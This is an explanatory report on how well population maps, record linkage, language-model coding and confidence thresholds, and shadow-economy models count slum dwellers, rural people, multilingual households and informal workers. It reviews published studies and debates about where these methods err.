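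The same researchers tried to measure the share of Lagos's population living in slums. The datasets gave 1% to 3%, while a household survey gave 56%. This comparison is much weaker because the dataset figures include only people in areas that a model had mapped as slums, whereas the survey counted any household that lacked adequate water, sanitation, flooring or space, wherever it was. The map also left out some small slums.

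Results also vary between cities. In São Paulo, a similar check found that a WorldPop map underestimated the slum population by only 6%.

### Why top-down maps get slums wrong

A simulation can separate the causes of error because the researchers know where everyone lives. In *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?* (2022), Thomson, Leasure and colleagues created an artificial population for Khomas, the region around Namibia's capital, and placed its households at real building locations. They removed some households to imitate old and incomplete censuses, then made 32 population maps from the results.

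The maps used WorldPop's "unconstrained" method, which can assign people to any land cell, even one without buildings. A random forest learns how population density relates to features such as roads and night lights, using one average density for each district or smaller census area. It then predicts the density of every 100-metre cell, and the software rescales the predictions to match the census totals.

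The averaging in the first step caused much of the error in slums. Suppose half of a census area is a slum with 400 people per hectare and the other half is empty. The random forest is trained on a single area with 200 people per hectare. It predicts averages of values from its training data, so before the final rescaling it can't give a cell a higher density than the densest training area. If no training area consists entirely of slum, the real density of a slum is outside the training data.

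*Improving the Accuracy of Gridded Population Estimates in Cities and Slums* (2021) tested remedies, also on a simulated Namibian population. In the simulation, 29.5% of people lived in slums, but the unconstrained maps gave a share of 20% or less. They also placed far too many people in rural areas. Adding residents' counts from slums to the training data didn't fix this. A "constrained" version, which uses building data to place people only where there are buildings, gave a share of about 27%.

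That is a large improvement, but a top-down map still depends on the census. In a review of published evidence, Thomson and colleagues found that censuses in low- and middle-income countries missed an average of 46% of slum residents, 6% of other urban residents and 7% of rural residents. The slum figures ranged from 5% to 100%, so the average is a rough guide at best. In their middle scenario, the simulated census missed 13,635 of 97,667 households, 10,501 of them in slums. Building data could help put the counted households in the right cells, but the map's total would still be 14% too low.

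### The dispute over dams and rural populations

Independent counts are harder to find in the countryside. *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, 2025) compared five global population maps with records of people who had to move because a new dam would flood their homes. National dam authorities usually count these people during planning, separately from any census.

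1. They took the outline of each reservoir and added up the people whom the map placed inside it, using a map for a date five to nine years before the dam's completion.
2. They multiplied the result by 1.23, because the outlines were on average 18.8% smaller than the reported reservoirs.
3. They added up the results for all the reservoirs and compared them with the total number of people reported as resettled.

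One study covered 307 areas in 35 countries, using maps dated from 1975 to 2010. All five maps undercounted the population, by 53% for WorldPop, 65% for Gridded Population of the World, 67% for GRUMP, 68% for LandScan and 84% for GHS-POP. The researchers suggested that incomplete rural censuses were a likely cause.

Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) write in *Billions uncounted?* that if the world's rural population were really that much larger than the maps show, between 1 and 2.6 billion people would be missing. They consider this unsupported and criticise several parts of the study's method. For example, people may leave long before a dam is finished. The Brombachsee project in Germany took almost 30 years, and the authorities bought the settlements soon after it began. A map from ten years before completion could correctly show an empty valley, but the study would count this as an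 error.

They also object that percentage errors can be misleading when few people are involved, as at another German dam where about 13 people lived. This is a good reason to distrust the results for individual countries, many of which have only one or two dams. It has little effect on the main result, which compares totals, because a dam with 13 residents barely changes them.

A bigger weakness is that 203 of the 307 areas were in China. Without them, the average result across the maps was similar, but GRUMP's bias shrank from −67% to −12%, while WorldPop's grew from −53% to −71%. The study had recommended WorldPop for large-scale work because it had the smallest bias, which was no longer true once the Chinese areas were excluded.

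A second reply came from Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, who make the maps. In *Reply to Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (2025), they explain that the maps treat lakes and reservoirs as fixed, so a map of the year 2000 may use a more recent outline of the water. If a dam flooded a valley in 2008, such a map moves the people who lived there in 2000 to nearby land. These residents are misplaced but still included in the census total. Uhl and colleagues estimate that reservoirs cause such errors for less than 2% of the world's rural population.

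This is a strong objection because the study tested the maps in the places where this problem would occur. WorldPop adds that the datasets largely agree when the comparison extends five kilometres beyond the reservoirs. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maps share much of their census data and could all be wrong together. The dam records also don't include the population of the surrounding five kilometres, so they can't be used to check the maps there.

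The replies show that the dam study did not find billions of missing people. A top-down map keeps the census total for each district, so a low figure for one valley doesn't show whether the census missed its residents. According to the *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's referees had raised a related concern before publication, that the study went too far in applying results from small settlements near reservoirs to rural areas as a whole. The researchers now accept part of this criticism. In a note dated 24 November 2026 on Aalto University's *“Significant proportion” of world’s rural population missing from global estimates, says study*, they say that people may be in the wrong place on the map even if the census counted them.

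But the replies don't show that rural censuses are complete, and reservoirs are not the only reason maps put people in the wrong place. GHS-POP places people only where its satellite data show buildings, and Láng-Ritter and colleagues cite evidence that those data detected only about 4% of rural buildings. Koebe and colleagues agree that maps often assign the residents of small settlements to the nearest larger one. *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) found errors unrelated to dams in Mexican cities, where GHS-POP overestimated the population of central areas and clearly underestimated it at the outskirts.

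Whether a map overcounts or undercounts rural people depends on its method. A map that places people only where buildings are detected can undercount them if small villages are missed. An unconstrained map can overcount them by spreading city residents over farmland, as in the Namibian simulation. Such a map could still undercount each village, even when its rural total is too high, because it places some people where nobody lives.

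Placing people a few kilometres from where they live makes little difference to a ministry dividing a budget among provinces, because it needs accurate provincial totals. The error matters more to a health agency deciding how many vaccines to send to a particular village, which needs the people to be in the right grid cells.

### Image networks on unfamiliar areas

The models described so far use measurements taken from images, such as the number of buildings. *A Hybrid State-Space Approach for Census-Tract Population Estimation* (2026) tested image networks, which take the image itself as input, on areas unlike those in their training data.

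The researchers trained three networks on satellite images and population counts from 2010 for US census tracts, small areas with a median population of about 4,000. To save computing power, they left out every tract whose image was larger than 512 by 512 pixels. This excluded about 14,000 tracts, or 19% of the total, most of them large and rural. The researchers then tested the networks on all of the 2020 census tracts outside Alaska and Hawaii, about 84,000, after shrinking the larger images to fit.

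The three networks did about equally well on 2010 tracts that were small enough for training but held back for testing. A Vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and compares all of them with one another, had the lowest average error, at 1,108 people per tract. On the 2020 tracts it did the worst of the three, and slightly worse than a rule that gives every tract the average population.

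The other two networks were MambaPop, which the researchers designed, and YOLOv11, an established image model. Both had typical errors of 25% to 40% on tracts up to nearly four times the size of the largest training image. On larger tracts, YOLOv11's typical error rose above 100%, while MambaPop's stayed between about 50% and 70%. MambaPop was the best of the three on the largest tracts, but its error was still too large for most planning. These results show that a network can keep working somewhat outside its training data, but how far depends on its design, and the 2010 test did not reveal the difference.

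MambaPop's estimates had much smaller errors when tracts were added up into counties and states. The median error was 16% for counties and 5.2% for states, and the researchers conclude that these totals are reliable. Part of that accuracy comes from the tract boundaries. The Census Bureau draws tracts to have roughly similar populations, so the number of tracts in a state is already a good guide to its population. Assigning each of the 84,000 tracts the 2010 median of 3,995 people would give a total of about 336 million, within about 2% of the census count for the same area.

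For single tracts, MambaPop's root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was only 11% lower than the error from assigning every tract the 2020 average. A country that hasn't had a good census for decades is unlikely to have up-to-date boundaries around areas of similar population, so the state-level results are weak evidence of how well MambaPop would do there.

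## How well do models handle households that speak other languages?

A model can estimate population from satellite images without anyone answering a question, but censuses and the surveys that agencies use to train and check their models depend on people's answers. Language can cause errors at four points in the process.

When a woman who speaks mainly Vietnamese receives a census form, she has to understand a translated question about who lives in her home. The census office has to record her written or spoken answer correctly, then code it, which means assigning it to a standard category. Finally, record linkage software has to recognise her name in other files. Better language models could help with all four steps, but they can't link her to files that don't include her.

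### Questions, answers and codes

A fluent translation can still change the count. If a Spanish form uses the word *familia* instead of referring to everyone living at the address, respondents may leave out a lodger and include a son who works in another state. The completed form would look normal, so software that checks for inconsistent answers would probably not flag it. Researchers can find such problems by trying the question on people who speak the language and asking how they decided whom to include. The 2026 Census Test can't provide this evidence because its form was only in English.

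Speech recognition adds another source of error if an agency uses it to transcribe interviews. Developers usually measure its accuracy by the word error rate:

*word error rate* = (*wrong words* + *missing words* + *added words*) / *words spoken*.

Suppose a respondent says "Mi abuela tiene sesenta años y vive con nosotros" ("My grandmother is sixty and lives with us"). If the software transcribes *sesenta* as *setenta*, the grandmother's age changes to seventy. If it transcribes *vive* as *vivía* ("used to live"), the household count drops by one. Both transcripts have one wrong word out of nine, an error rate of 11%, even though the first error leaves the count unchanged.

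Many bilingual people switch languages mid-sentence. Speech recognition software set to a single language may replace the other language's words with similar-sounding ones. A low average error rate could hide these errors if most test speakers use one language and have a common accent. For a census, a more useful test would check whether the software gets the number of residents and their ages right, with separate results for accented and mixed-language speech.

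Coding survey answers can lose information even when the answers are clear. The American Community Survey asks people to write in any language other than English that they speak at home. According to *Examining Multilingualism in the United States Using ACS Language Write-ins* (2026), the Census Bureau processes only the first language when someone lists several. A person who wrote "Spanish, Mixtec" would count only as a Spanish speaker, and officials using the data to plan interpreting services could overlook the need for Mixtec. A model trained on the existing codes would learn to drop the second language too. The paper describes an algorithm that classifies the complete answer.

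### Matching names across spellings

One common Chinese surname is usually written Zhang in mainland China and Chang in Taiwan, because the two places have used different systems for writing Chinese in the Latin alphabet. An immigrant could appear under one spelling in a tax file and the other in a survey.

Linkage software often compares names with the Jaro-Winkler score, which runs from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical spellings. It starts with the Jaro score:

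*J* = (*c* / *length*<sub>1</sub> + *c* / *length*<sub>2</sub> + (*c* − *t*) / *c*) / 3.

Here *c* is the number of letters that match in roughly the same position, and *t* is half the number of matching letters that are out of order. Zhang and Chang match on four of five letters, all in order, so the score is (0.8 + 0.8 + 1) / 3, or 0.867.

The second step raises the score of names that begin the same way, adding 0.1 × (1 − *J*) for each matching letter at the start, up to four. Zhang and Chang start with different letters, so their score stays at 0.867. Zhong and Zhang are different surnames but share their first two letters, so they score 0.893. A cut-off of 0.88 would accept the two different surnames and reject the two spellings of the same one. The increase makes sense for typing errors, which are less common at the start of a word, but a change of transliteration system often alters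 the first letter.

The software may never score two records for the same person, because comparing every record with every other would take too long. Instead, it sorts records into blocks that agree on certain details and compares only those in the same block. *Statistical Assessment of Record Linkage*, a Census Bureau presentation (Brown, 2023), describes one search that uses the exact date of birth and parts of the name. If one of those parts is the first letter of the surname, that search won't compare Zhang with Chang. A separate search by address can still match them if the address is consistent, which is less likely for many immigrant households. Another search compares the first name in one file with the last name in the other, which should help people from countries where the family name comes first, such as China and Vietnam.

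Agreement or disagreement on a name is also stronger evidence in some groups than in others. In the earlier invented example of record linkage, surnames agreed in 95% of true pairs and 0.5% of false ones, so a disagreement divides the odds of a match by about 20. If differences in transliteration lower the agreement among true pairs to 70% in one immigrant group, a disagreement should divide the odds by only 3.3, and the general rule makes the odds six times too low. Common surnames cause the opposite problem. If a fifth of the people in a neighbourhood are called Nguyen, agreement on that name should multiply the odds by about 5, and software that used the general figure of 190 could link two different people.

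### Who does not receive an identification key?

In *The Nature of the Bias When Studying Only Linkable Person Records*, Bond, Brown and colleagues (2014) measured how often the Census Bureau's software could assign its anonymous key to people in the American Community Survey. The survey doesn't collect Social Security numbers, so the software relied on names, dates of birth, sex and addresses. For the 2010 data, the Bureau tested several new searches and added people with taxpayer numbers to the reference file.

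| Group | Received a key, 2009 | Received a key, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 88.1% | 92.6% |
| Speaks English poorly | 58.3% | 77.0% |
| Speaks another language at home | 76.7% | 87.5% |
| Speaks only English at home | 90.7% | 93.8% |
| Hispanic | 74.4% | 87.1% |
| Asian | 85.1% | 90.8% |
| Noncitizen | 56.7% | 78.2% |
| Naturalised citizen | 89.1% | 92.8% |
| Moved from abroad in the past year | 50.3% | 72.1% |

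The changes helped every group, and the groups with the lowest rates gained the most. Still, 23.0% of people who spoke English poorly had no key in 2010, compared with 6.7% of everyone else. The published rates imply that people who spoke English poorly were about 4.4% of the population but 14% of those without a key.

These results come from real survey records, but they don't isolate the effect of language. A person may have no key because they gave a different version of their name, moved recently, or aren't in the government's reference files. Bond and colleagues mention Hispanic respondents who give both a paternal and a maternal surname, which are harder to split up and match. The researchers attribute much of the improvement for noncitizens to the added taxpayer numbers. This suggests that many noncitizens failed to match because the reference file didn't include them, not because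 the software mishandled their names.

The 2010 gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic people also shrank, from 6.5 percentage points to 1.1, when the researchers controlled for characteristics such as citizenship, English ability and recent moves. Name matching could still account for more than 1.1 points of the gap, because people whose names are hard to match often share those characteristics. The study grouped all languages other than English together, so it can't show whether the software did worse with Arabic names than with Spanish ones.

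*Non-Random Assignment of Individual Identifiers and Selection into Linked Data* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper covering surveys from 2005 to 2022, also reports that the share of people with keys varies widely between groups. Studying only workers with keys tends to overstate average earnings. Reweighting can reduce this bias, but in an earlier presentation of the same research, Raze, Perales and Landivar (2024) found that reweighting by only age, sex, race and ethnicity made it worse for Hispanic workers. A fuller version added details such as citizenship and English ability, which administrative records often lack.

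Some of the links the software makes are wrong. Brown reports that links are both more common and more reliable for white people, non-Hispanic people and older people. Administrative records usually don't distinguish between Asian groups, according to Advancing Justice – AAJC's *Assessing Availability and Quality of Administrative Records*, so it is difficult to check the links for a particular Asian community. One community's rate could therefore be much lower than the 90.8% rate for Asian residents as a whole.

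A low key rate doesn't always go with a net undercount. Asian residents had a below-average key rate in 2010 but a net overcount in the 2020 census. People who described themselves as "some other race" had a key rate of 84.9% and a net undercount of 4.3% (Fortune, *Some minority groups missed at higher rate in 2020 US census*, 2022). Failed links can cause both omissions and duplicates.

One calculation suggests that the usual surveys underrepresent people who speak other languages. When researchers reweighted the American Community Survey to match the records-based simulation of the 2020 census, the share of people aged five and over who spoke a language other than English at home rose from 21.5% to 24.1%. The method assumes that the missing people speak the same languages as respondents of the same age group, sex, Hispanic origin, citizenship and county, so it can't detect a language community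 that rarely answers the survey.

### Abstention in other languages

An agency could use a language model to translate or code answers and have it abstain when its confidence is low. Most research on how well this works across languages uses general benchmarks, such as tests of reading comprehension and general knowledge, rather than census data. These benchmarks can show whether a method that works in English fails in other languages, but the size of the failure could be quite different for census answers.

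Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) carried out the first study of this problem in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*. They tested existing abstention methods on questions machine-translated from English. Their main score was the share of questions on which the model either answered correctly or abstained when its answer was wrong.

One existing method is to ask the model how confident it is. On a general-knowledge test with the model Aya-13B, this method scored 61% in high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, and 49% in low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages, the model gave the same confidence, for example 0.8, for almost every question. This makes a confidence threshold useless, because it either accepts or rejects nearly all the answers.

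Feng and colleagues proposed a method in which the model answers the question, writes three reviews of its answer in languages related to the question's, and uses the reviews to decide whether to abstain. With GPT-4 on the same test, the method scored 68% in low-resource languages, compared with 62% for the best existing method. That was still 11 points below its score of 79% in high-resource languages.

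The score can be misleading for low-resource languages, because a model that is wrong about 60% of the questions in a language would score 60% by never answering. The improvement is still useful, but an agency would also need to know how many questions the model answered and how many it got right.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measures calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In four sets of results, this error was 6 to 19 percentage points higher for low-resource languages than for high-resource ones. The paper then looks for better confidence estimates in a model's intermediate layers, the stages of calculation before its final output.

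### Why an English threshold can fail

Newer models are more accurate, but their confidence still doesn't fall enough when they work in other languages. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 "decision models" on the same questions in English and 13 other languages. Decision models are language models trained to give a probability for each of a fixed set of options, so they are fairly similar to a tool that assigns survey answers to categories. For each model, the researchers found the confidence threshold above which 95% of its English answers were correct, then applied that threshold to the other languages.

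| Language | Change in accuracy from English (points) | Change in confidence from English (points) | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | −1.8 | −0.9 | 93.4% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| Vietnamese | −2.6 | −1.4 | 93.3% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

The models answered 85% of questions in English and 80% in Tamil, and abstained on the rest. At the same rates, if they processed 10,000 census answers in each language, they would accept 8,500 English answers with 425 errors (5%) and 8,000 Tamil answers with 800 errors (10%). Raising the threshold for accepting an answer until 95% of the accepted Tamil answers were correct would reduce the Tamil answer rate to 60%. Clerks would then have to handle 4,000 Tamil answers, compared with 1,500 English ones.

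To set the right threshold for each language, an agency needs answers in that language that people have already checked. With 50 checked answers per language, the average accuracy of accepted answers was 93.7%, and with 500 it was 94.9%. The Census Bureau could easily collect 500 answers in Spanish, but a survey might not get that many from a small language community.

The choice of model also matters. The eight models built on Qwen3.8, a Chinese open-weight model, lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. All the groups of models did about equally well in Spanish, so a trial in Spanish would not have revealed the weakness in Tamil.

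Machine-translated tests can overstate how well a model handles other languages. On one reading test, the models averaged 94.1% on questions translated by people and 97.7% on the same questions translated by a language model, close to the 98.8% they scored in English. For Tamil, the gap with English was 15.3 points with human translations and 6.2 points with machine translations. Du and colleagues think this may be because machine translations stay closer to the English original. Census answers written in other languages have no English original, so an agency should test its model on answers that people wrote in their own language.

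An agency with few clerks might have them check a fixed share of all answers, starting with the least certain, instead of setting a threshold. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested a similar arrangement where small language models passed uncertain questions to larger ones in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. When the researchers ranked the questions in all four languages together, the share passed on differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. Passing on the same share in each language removed this difference and barely changed overall accuracy.

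A language in which the model makes more errors needs more checks, so giving every language an equal share is not always best. The model's confidence may also be a poor guide to where the errors are. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, low confidence was hardly better than chance at identifying the mistakes that the larger model could correct. Hossen and colleagues used models with no more than four billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, so their results may overstate the problem for an agency that can afford a stronger model.

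### Who lives here?

In some households, members would give different answers about who lives there because they have different ideas of what a household is. One person usually fills in the form for everyone. Advancing Justice – AAJC points out that the average US household had 2.53 people in 2020, so someone else probably supplied the information for more than 60% of people. In a multilingual home, the person who fills in the form may be the one who reads English best, even if someone else knows more about who lives there.

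In an invented example, a couple live with their two children, rent a room to another couple who speak a different language, and house a cousin who has no other home. The older child lists only the four members of the immediate family on the census form. The mother would have listed six people, and an interviewer who explained the census rules would have found seven.

If the census accepts the form, the house may enter the training data with four residents. A model that learns to predict four people for such homes will get a good test score. Suppose the model matches the recorded answer for 95% of shared homes, but the recorded answer is right for only 70%. The model is then right for between 65% and 75% of these homes. Letting the model abstain when its confidence is low won't fix this, because its confidence reflects how well it predicts the recorded answer, not how well it predicts the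 true number of residents.

Administrative records might reveal the other residents, but they are also hard to interpret. The National Academies warn that records for one home can describe different groups who lived there at different times close to census day. Two families in the records could be sharing the home, or one could have moved out before the other arrived.

The Census Bureau's software has a household search that starts with someone who already has an identification key and looks for people recorded at that person's past addresses. This could help identify a daughter whose name has two spellings. It is less likely to help with lodgers who have never lived with the main family before, and it can't start in a home where nobody has a key.

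An agency could send interviewers who speak each family's language to a sample of shared homes to ask whether anyone else sleeps there and where each person usually lives. The families' answers would provide better training data and a fairer test of the model, although residents who fear eviction or deportation might still leave some people out.

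## How well can models measure informal work and income?

A census can count everyone in a shared home but record little about how they earn a living. Officials learn about work from labour force surveys, tax and payroll files, and increasingly models, but all of these work best for people with one regular job.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, uses *informal sector* to describe businesses, such as an unregistered market stall, and *informal employment* to describe jobs. Informal employment includes any job without basic legal or social protection, such as one where the employer pays no social security contributions. WIEGO, a research network on informal workers, points out that informal employment also exists in the formal sector. For example, a registered hotel may pay a cleaner in cash.

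UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth* puts informal employment at 57.9% of all employment in 2025, almost the same share as in 2015. The ILO expects 2.1 billion people to hold informal jobs by 2026, according to a statement republished by eTrade for all. In sub-Saharan Africa and the least developed countries, nearly nine in ten workers are informal. UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment* puts the 2024 share in the least developed countries at 93.8% for women and 86.4% for men, yet few of these workers appear in the records.

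The share of workers in informal employment depends on who counts as employed. International rules from 1982 count a farmer who grows food only for the family as employed. Rules from 2013 exclude that farmer because they limit employment to work for pay or profit. Our World in Data's *Share of workers in informal employment* (2026) warns that figures under the old and new definitions are not fully comparable. Suppose a country has 3 million formal workers, 5 million informal workers and 2 million subsistence farmers (invented figures). Its informal share is 70% under the old rules and 62.5% under the new ones.

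Tax and payroll files show little informal work because employers who report a worker usually have to pay contributions too, and someone selling vegetables from a cart has no employer to file a report. The files show only part of some people's work, such as the factory job of someone who also drives a taxi for cash at weekends. Someone with no payroll record may be working informally, unemployed, studying or caring for a relative.

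An agency could estimate the number of informal workers by subtracting people with payroll records from all workers in a survey, much as demographers estimate the number of immigrants without legal status. Suppose a survey finds 10 million workers, of whom 7 million have formal jobs. If software fails to link 5% of the formal workers to their payroll records, 350,000 of them will be counted as informal, and the estimate will be 3.35 million instead of 3 million.

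### Turning job descriptions into codes

Survey respondents usually describe their work in their own words, and an agency then assigns each answer standard codes for occupation and industry. These codes don't show whether a job is informal, since a tailor can work for a registered firm or at home for cash. But statisticians use them to describe what informal workers do, and a few codes, such as the one for subsistence farmers, help determine whether someone counts as employed.

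*Automated coding of Standard Industrial and Occupational Classifications (SIC/SOC)*, from the Data Science Campus at the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), describes an ONS test in which researchers fitted a logistic regression to the words and short phrases in 360,000 census answers that already had codes. The software accepts the most probable code if its probability is above a threshold, and otherwise refers the answer to a human coder.

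The model automatically coded 73% of the census answers held back from training, with 95% accuracy, and referred the rest. If it had coded every answer, its accuracy would have been 84%, which implies only about 54% accuracy on the answers it referred, so the threshold was selecting the more difficult ones.

Researchers trained a combined model on answers from the census and the Labour Force Survey and set thresholds intended to give 95% accuracy. The model worked less well on three other surveys that were not in the training data.

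| Survey | In the training data? | Coded automatically | Accuracy of those codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Yes | 73% | 95% |
| Labour Force Survey | Yes | 70% | 96% |
| Coronavirus Infection Survey | No | 66% | 90% |
| Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings | No | 67% | 87% |
| Destination of Leavers from Higher Education | No | 48% | 81% |

The first two rows come from separate models, each trained on one survey. Some of the decline is because the last two surveys had fewer than 900 test answers each and less text per answer. All five surveys come from one country, though, and a market trader's answers in another country could differ much more.

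US agencies also refer uncertain answers to staff. The Census Bureau's older system sends both the occupation and the industry code to a clerk if either scores below 88%, according to slides published by the National Academies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) shows that software assigned 26% of occupation codes in a survey of workplace injuries in 2014, 90% in 2019, 65% in 2020 and 89% in 2023. The Bureau doesn't explain the drop in 2020, though the pandemic is an obvious possibility. The survey collects information from employers, so its high rates are little evidence of how well software would code off-the-books work.

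All these accuracy figures measure agreement with human coders, who often disagree with one another. Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, reports that two experts at the Bureau of Labor Statistics coding the same description agree about 70% of the time. A model can exceed that rate by learning one office's coding habits, but those habits may be wrong for another office. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) cites a comparison of seven algorithms on five sets of job descriptions, in which the choice of algorithm mattered less than the data and the original coding.

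Newer systems use language models to collect better job descriptions. *SOCbot* (2026) describes a model that codes a job title during the interview and generates follow-up questions about tasks, industry or qualifications when its confidence is low. The model was about as reliable as trained human coders. The Office for National Statistics' *Survey Assist* also uses a language model to generate extra questions. Asking them during the interview should help with informal work, because a clerk who later codes an answer such as "I sell things" can't ask the seller what they sell and for whom.

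Language models bring smaller gains when they only code answers that someone has already written down. In the ONS Data Science Campus's *ClassifAI*, a language model was only slightly more accurate than the earlier approach at assigning industry codes to answers that clerks had been able to code.

### Coding unfamiliar and informal jobs

Older occupational coding tools usually lose much of their accuracy when an agency uses them in a new setting. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) reports that published tools were 46% to 79% accurate on data like their training data, but three tools tested on outside data were 17%, 20% and 26% accurate.

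Their own system doesn't learn from jobs that people have already coded. It searches the official index of occupations for 30 possible codes, ranks them, and has a language model choose one. The researchers tested it on 36,062 job descriptions from AsiaLymph, a health study in East Asia. It was 42.6% accurate, while human coders at different centres agreed with one another 51% to 56% of the time. The language model can choose the correct code only if the search finds it. The correct code was among the 30 candidates for 87.8% of the descriptions, and among the top five after ranking for 69.4%.

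Accuracy varied widely between occupations. The system coded 95% of primary school teachers correctly but only 3.9% of "market gardeners and crop growers", who made up 7.1% of the sample. It gave almost half of these growers a more detailed code for field crops and vegetables, and about a sixth a code for farm labourers. Langezaal and colleagues attribute the first mistake to the system's tendency to choose a more detailed code than the description supports. The second mistake could matter more to a study of informality, because it records people who run their own farms as hired workers.

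The system did even worse on company directors, at 2.3%. Descriptions rarely gave the size of the business, and the system usually classified managers as running small ones. It also never assigned 55 rare codes correctly. Some of these errors may have come from translating the answers from Chinese and converting their codes from a Chinese classification.

A study in Zambia tested language models in conditions closer to those that many aid agencies face. Rossow, Edison and colleagues (2025) compared the models with the interviewers who normally choose codes in the field, in *Transforming Zambia’s Labour Force Survey Using Artificial Intelligence*. Officials from the national statistics agency independently coded 1,000 answers as a benchmark.

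The models chose the right occupation for 60% to 63% of answers, compared with about 51% for interviewers. They chose the right industry for 57% to 66%, compared with about 48% for interviewers. The cheapest model, GPT-5 Nano, cost $1.07 per 1,000 answers. At that price, coding the jobs of everyone employed in Zambia's 2022 census would cost roughly $4,250. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, but the researchers thought these scores were close to the maximum on their data, because many of the remaining errors came from incomplete descriptions or mistakes in the benchmark.

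Interviewers often wrote nearly the same few words for a person's job title, duties and business. The researchers recommend recording whether a farmer grows crops mainly to eat or to sell, whether someone works independently, and whether a trader works in a shop, at a market or by the roadside. Those details would also help identify informal work.

Rossow and colleagues note that the international codes are less useful where informality is high and people do several kinds of work at once. A woman who farms in the morning, sells cooked food at noon and sews in the evening gets only one code, for her main job. Better descriptions won't fix this mismatch between the classification and the economy. The models also sometimes misread answers by treating them as if they came from a developed country.

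Changing the coding method can change the apparent structure of the economy. When the researchers recoded 7,701 workers from the 2022 survey, 32.8% were in service occupations, compared with 27.7% under the interviewers' codes. They suggest that Zambia may have moved further towards services than officials thought. That is plausible, since the models did better on the benchmark, but a model that gets more than a third of detailed codes wrong could also be assigning too many workers to services. Having experts code a sample of the workers whose classification changed would help settle this.

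### Confidence on census records

Referral rules work only if a model's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. Cruz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, using American Community Survey records of about 3.2 million people. Their software turns a person's answers about age, education, job and so on into text. It then asks a language model a question, such as whether the person has a high income, and reads the probability the model assigns to each possible answer.

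Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were consistently too uncertain, while instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, were overconfident. The further training generally made the probabilities of multiple-choice answers less reliable, but improved calibration when the model stated its probability as a number. An agency could therefore get different referral rates from the same model by changing how it asks for the model's confidence.

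Excessive uncertainty and overconfidence can both distort a count. A natural way to estimate the size of a group is to add up everyone's probability of belonging to it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are informal workers and a model has no information that distinguishes them from the others. A calibrated model gives each person 10%, for a total of 100. An overly uncertain model might give each person 30%, for a total of 300, and an overconfident one might give each person 2%, for a total of 20.

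This test leaves out people who avoid surveys. Its models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to current models. But in 2026 tests, described in the previous section, Du and colleagues found a related problem in much newer models. When the language changed, the models' confidence fell less than their accuracy.

### Estimating the shadow economy from indirect signs

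Economists sometimes try to measure hidden work without identifying any workers. A common method is the multiple indicators multiple causes model, or MIMIC. It treats the shadow economy as an unobserved quantity *h* with measurable causes, such as taxes and unemployment, and measurable effects, such as the use of cash:

*h* = *a*<sub>1</sub> × *cause*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> × *cause*<sub>2</sub> + … + *error*

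*indicator*<sub>j</sub> = *b*<sub>j</sub> × *h* + *error*<sub>j</sub>.

The analyst estimates the *a* and *b* terms from how the causes and indicators vary together over time or between countries. But the data can't determine the scale of *h*, because the model fits just as well if every value of *h* doubles, the *a* terms double and the *b* terms halve.

To get a percentage of national income, the analyst first fixes one of the *b* terms, which gives an index, and then scales the index to match an outside estimate for one year. This second step is called calibration, but it is unrelated to the calibration of a model's confidence. Suppose the index rises by 20% over ten years. With the same causes and indicators, an outside estimate of 10% of national income for the first year gives 12% for the last year, while an estimate of 20% gives 24%.

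The econometrician Trevor Breusch (2005), in *Estimating the Underground Economy using MIMIC Models*, re-examined three applications of the method and two of the extra steps that analysts take: using outside data to set the level, and replacing each year's figures with changes from the year before. He called the method "subjective and pliable in practice" and concluded that it was unsuitable for estimating the underground economy. Dell'Anno and Schneider, whose work was one of the three applications, answered his criticisms and defended the method's continued use in *Estimating the underground economy by using MIMIC models* (2006).

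The argument resumed ten years later. After the economist Edgar Feige criticised his estimates, Friedrich Schneider (2016) replied in *Comment on Feige's Paper* that his data was properly documented and that Feige's own figures were open to the same objections. Feige (2016) responded in *Professor Schneider's Shadow Economy, "What do we really know?"* that Schneider's results suffered from conceptual flaws and arbitrary changes to the data, and that other researchers couldn't replicate them from the documentation. *Implausible Large Differences in the Sizes of Underground Economies* (2017) then identified double counting in MIMIC estimates and proposed a correction.

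The critics have the better case about the level of the shadow economy, because that level comes from the outside estimate, and how well the model fits the data doesn't show whether that estimate is right. Schneider may be right that rival estimates have similar weaknesses, but that doesn't make his own more reliable. The method is easier to defend for tracking trends, provided the links between hidden activity and indicators such as cash use stay stable. The spread of mobile payments could break the link with cash.

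Other methods use more direct evidence. *Do Different Estimation Methods Lead to Implausible Differences* compares MIMIC with methods based on surveys of company managers, gaps between household income and spending, and discrepancies in the national accounts. According to *Measuring the unobservable*, statistical offices' own estimates are the best source on the size of the informal economy because they can run special surveys and use confidential records, but econometric methods still have a role.

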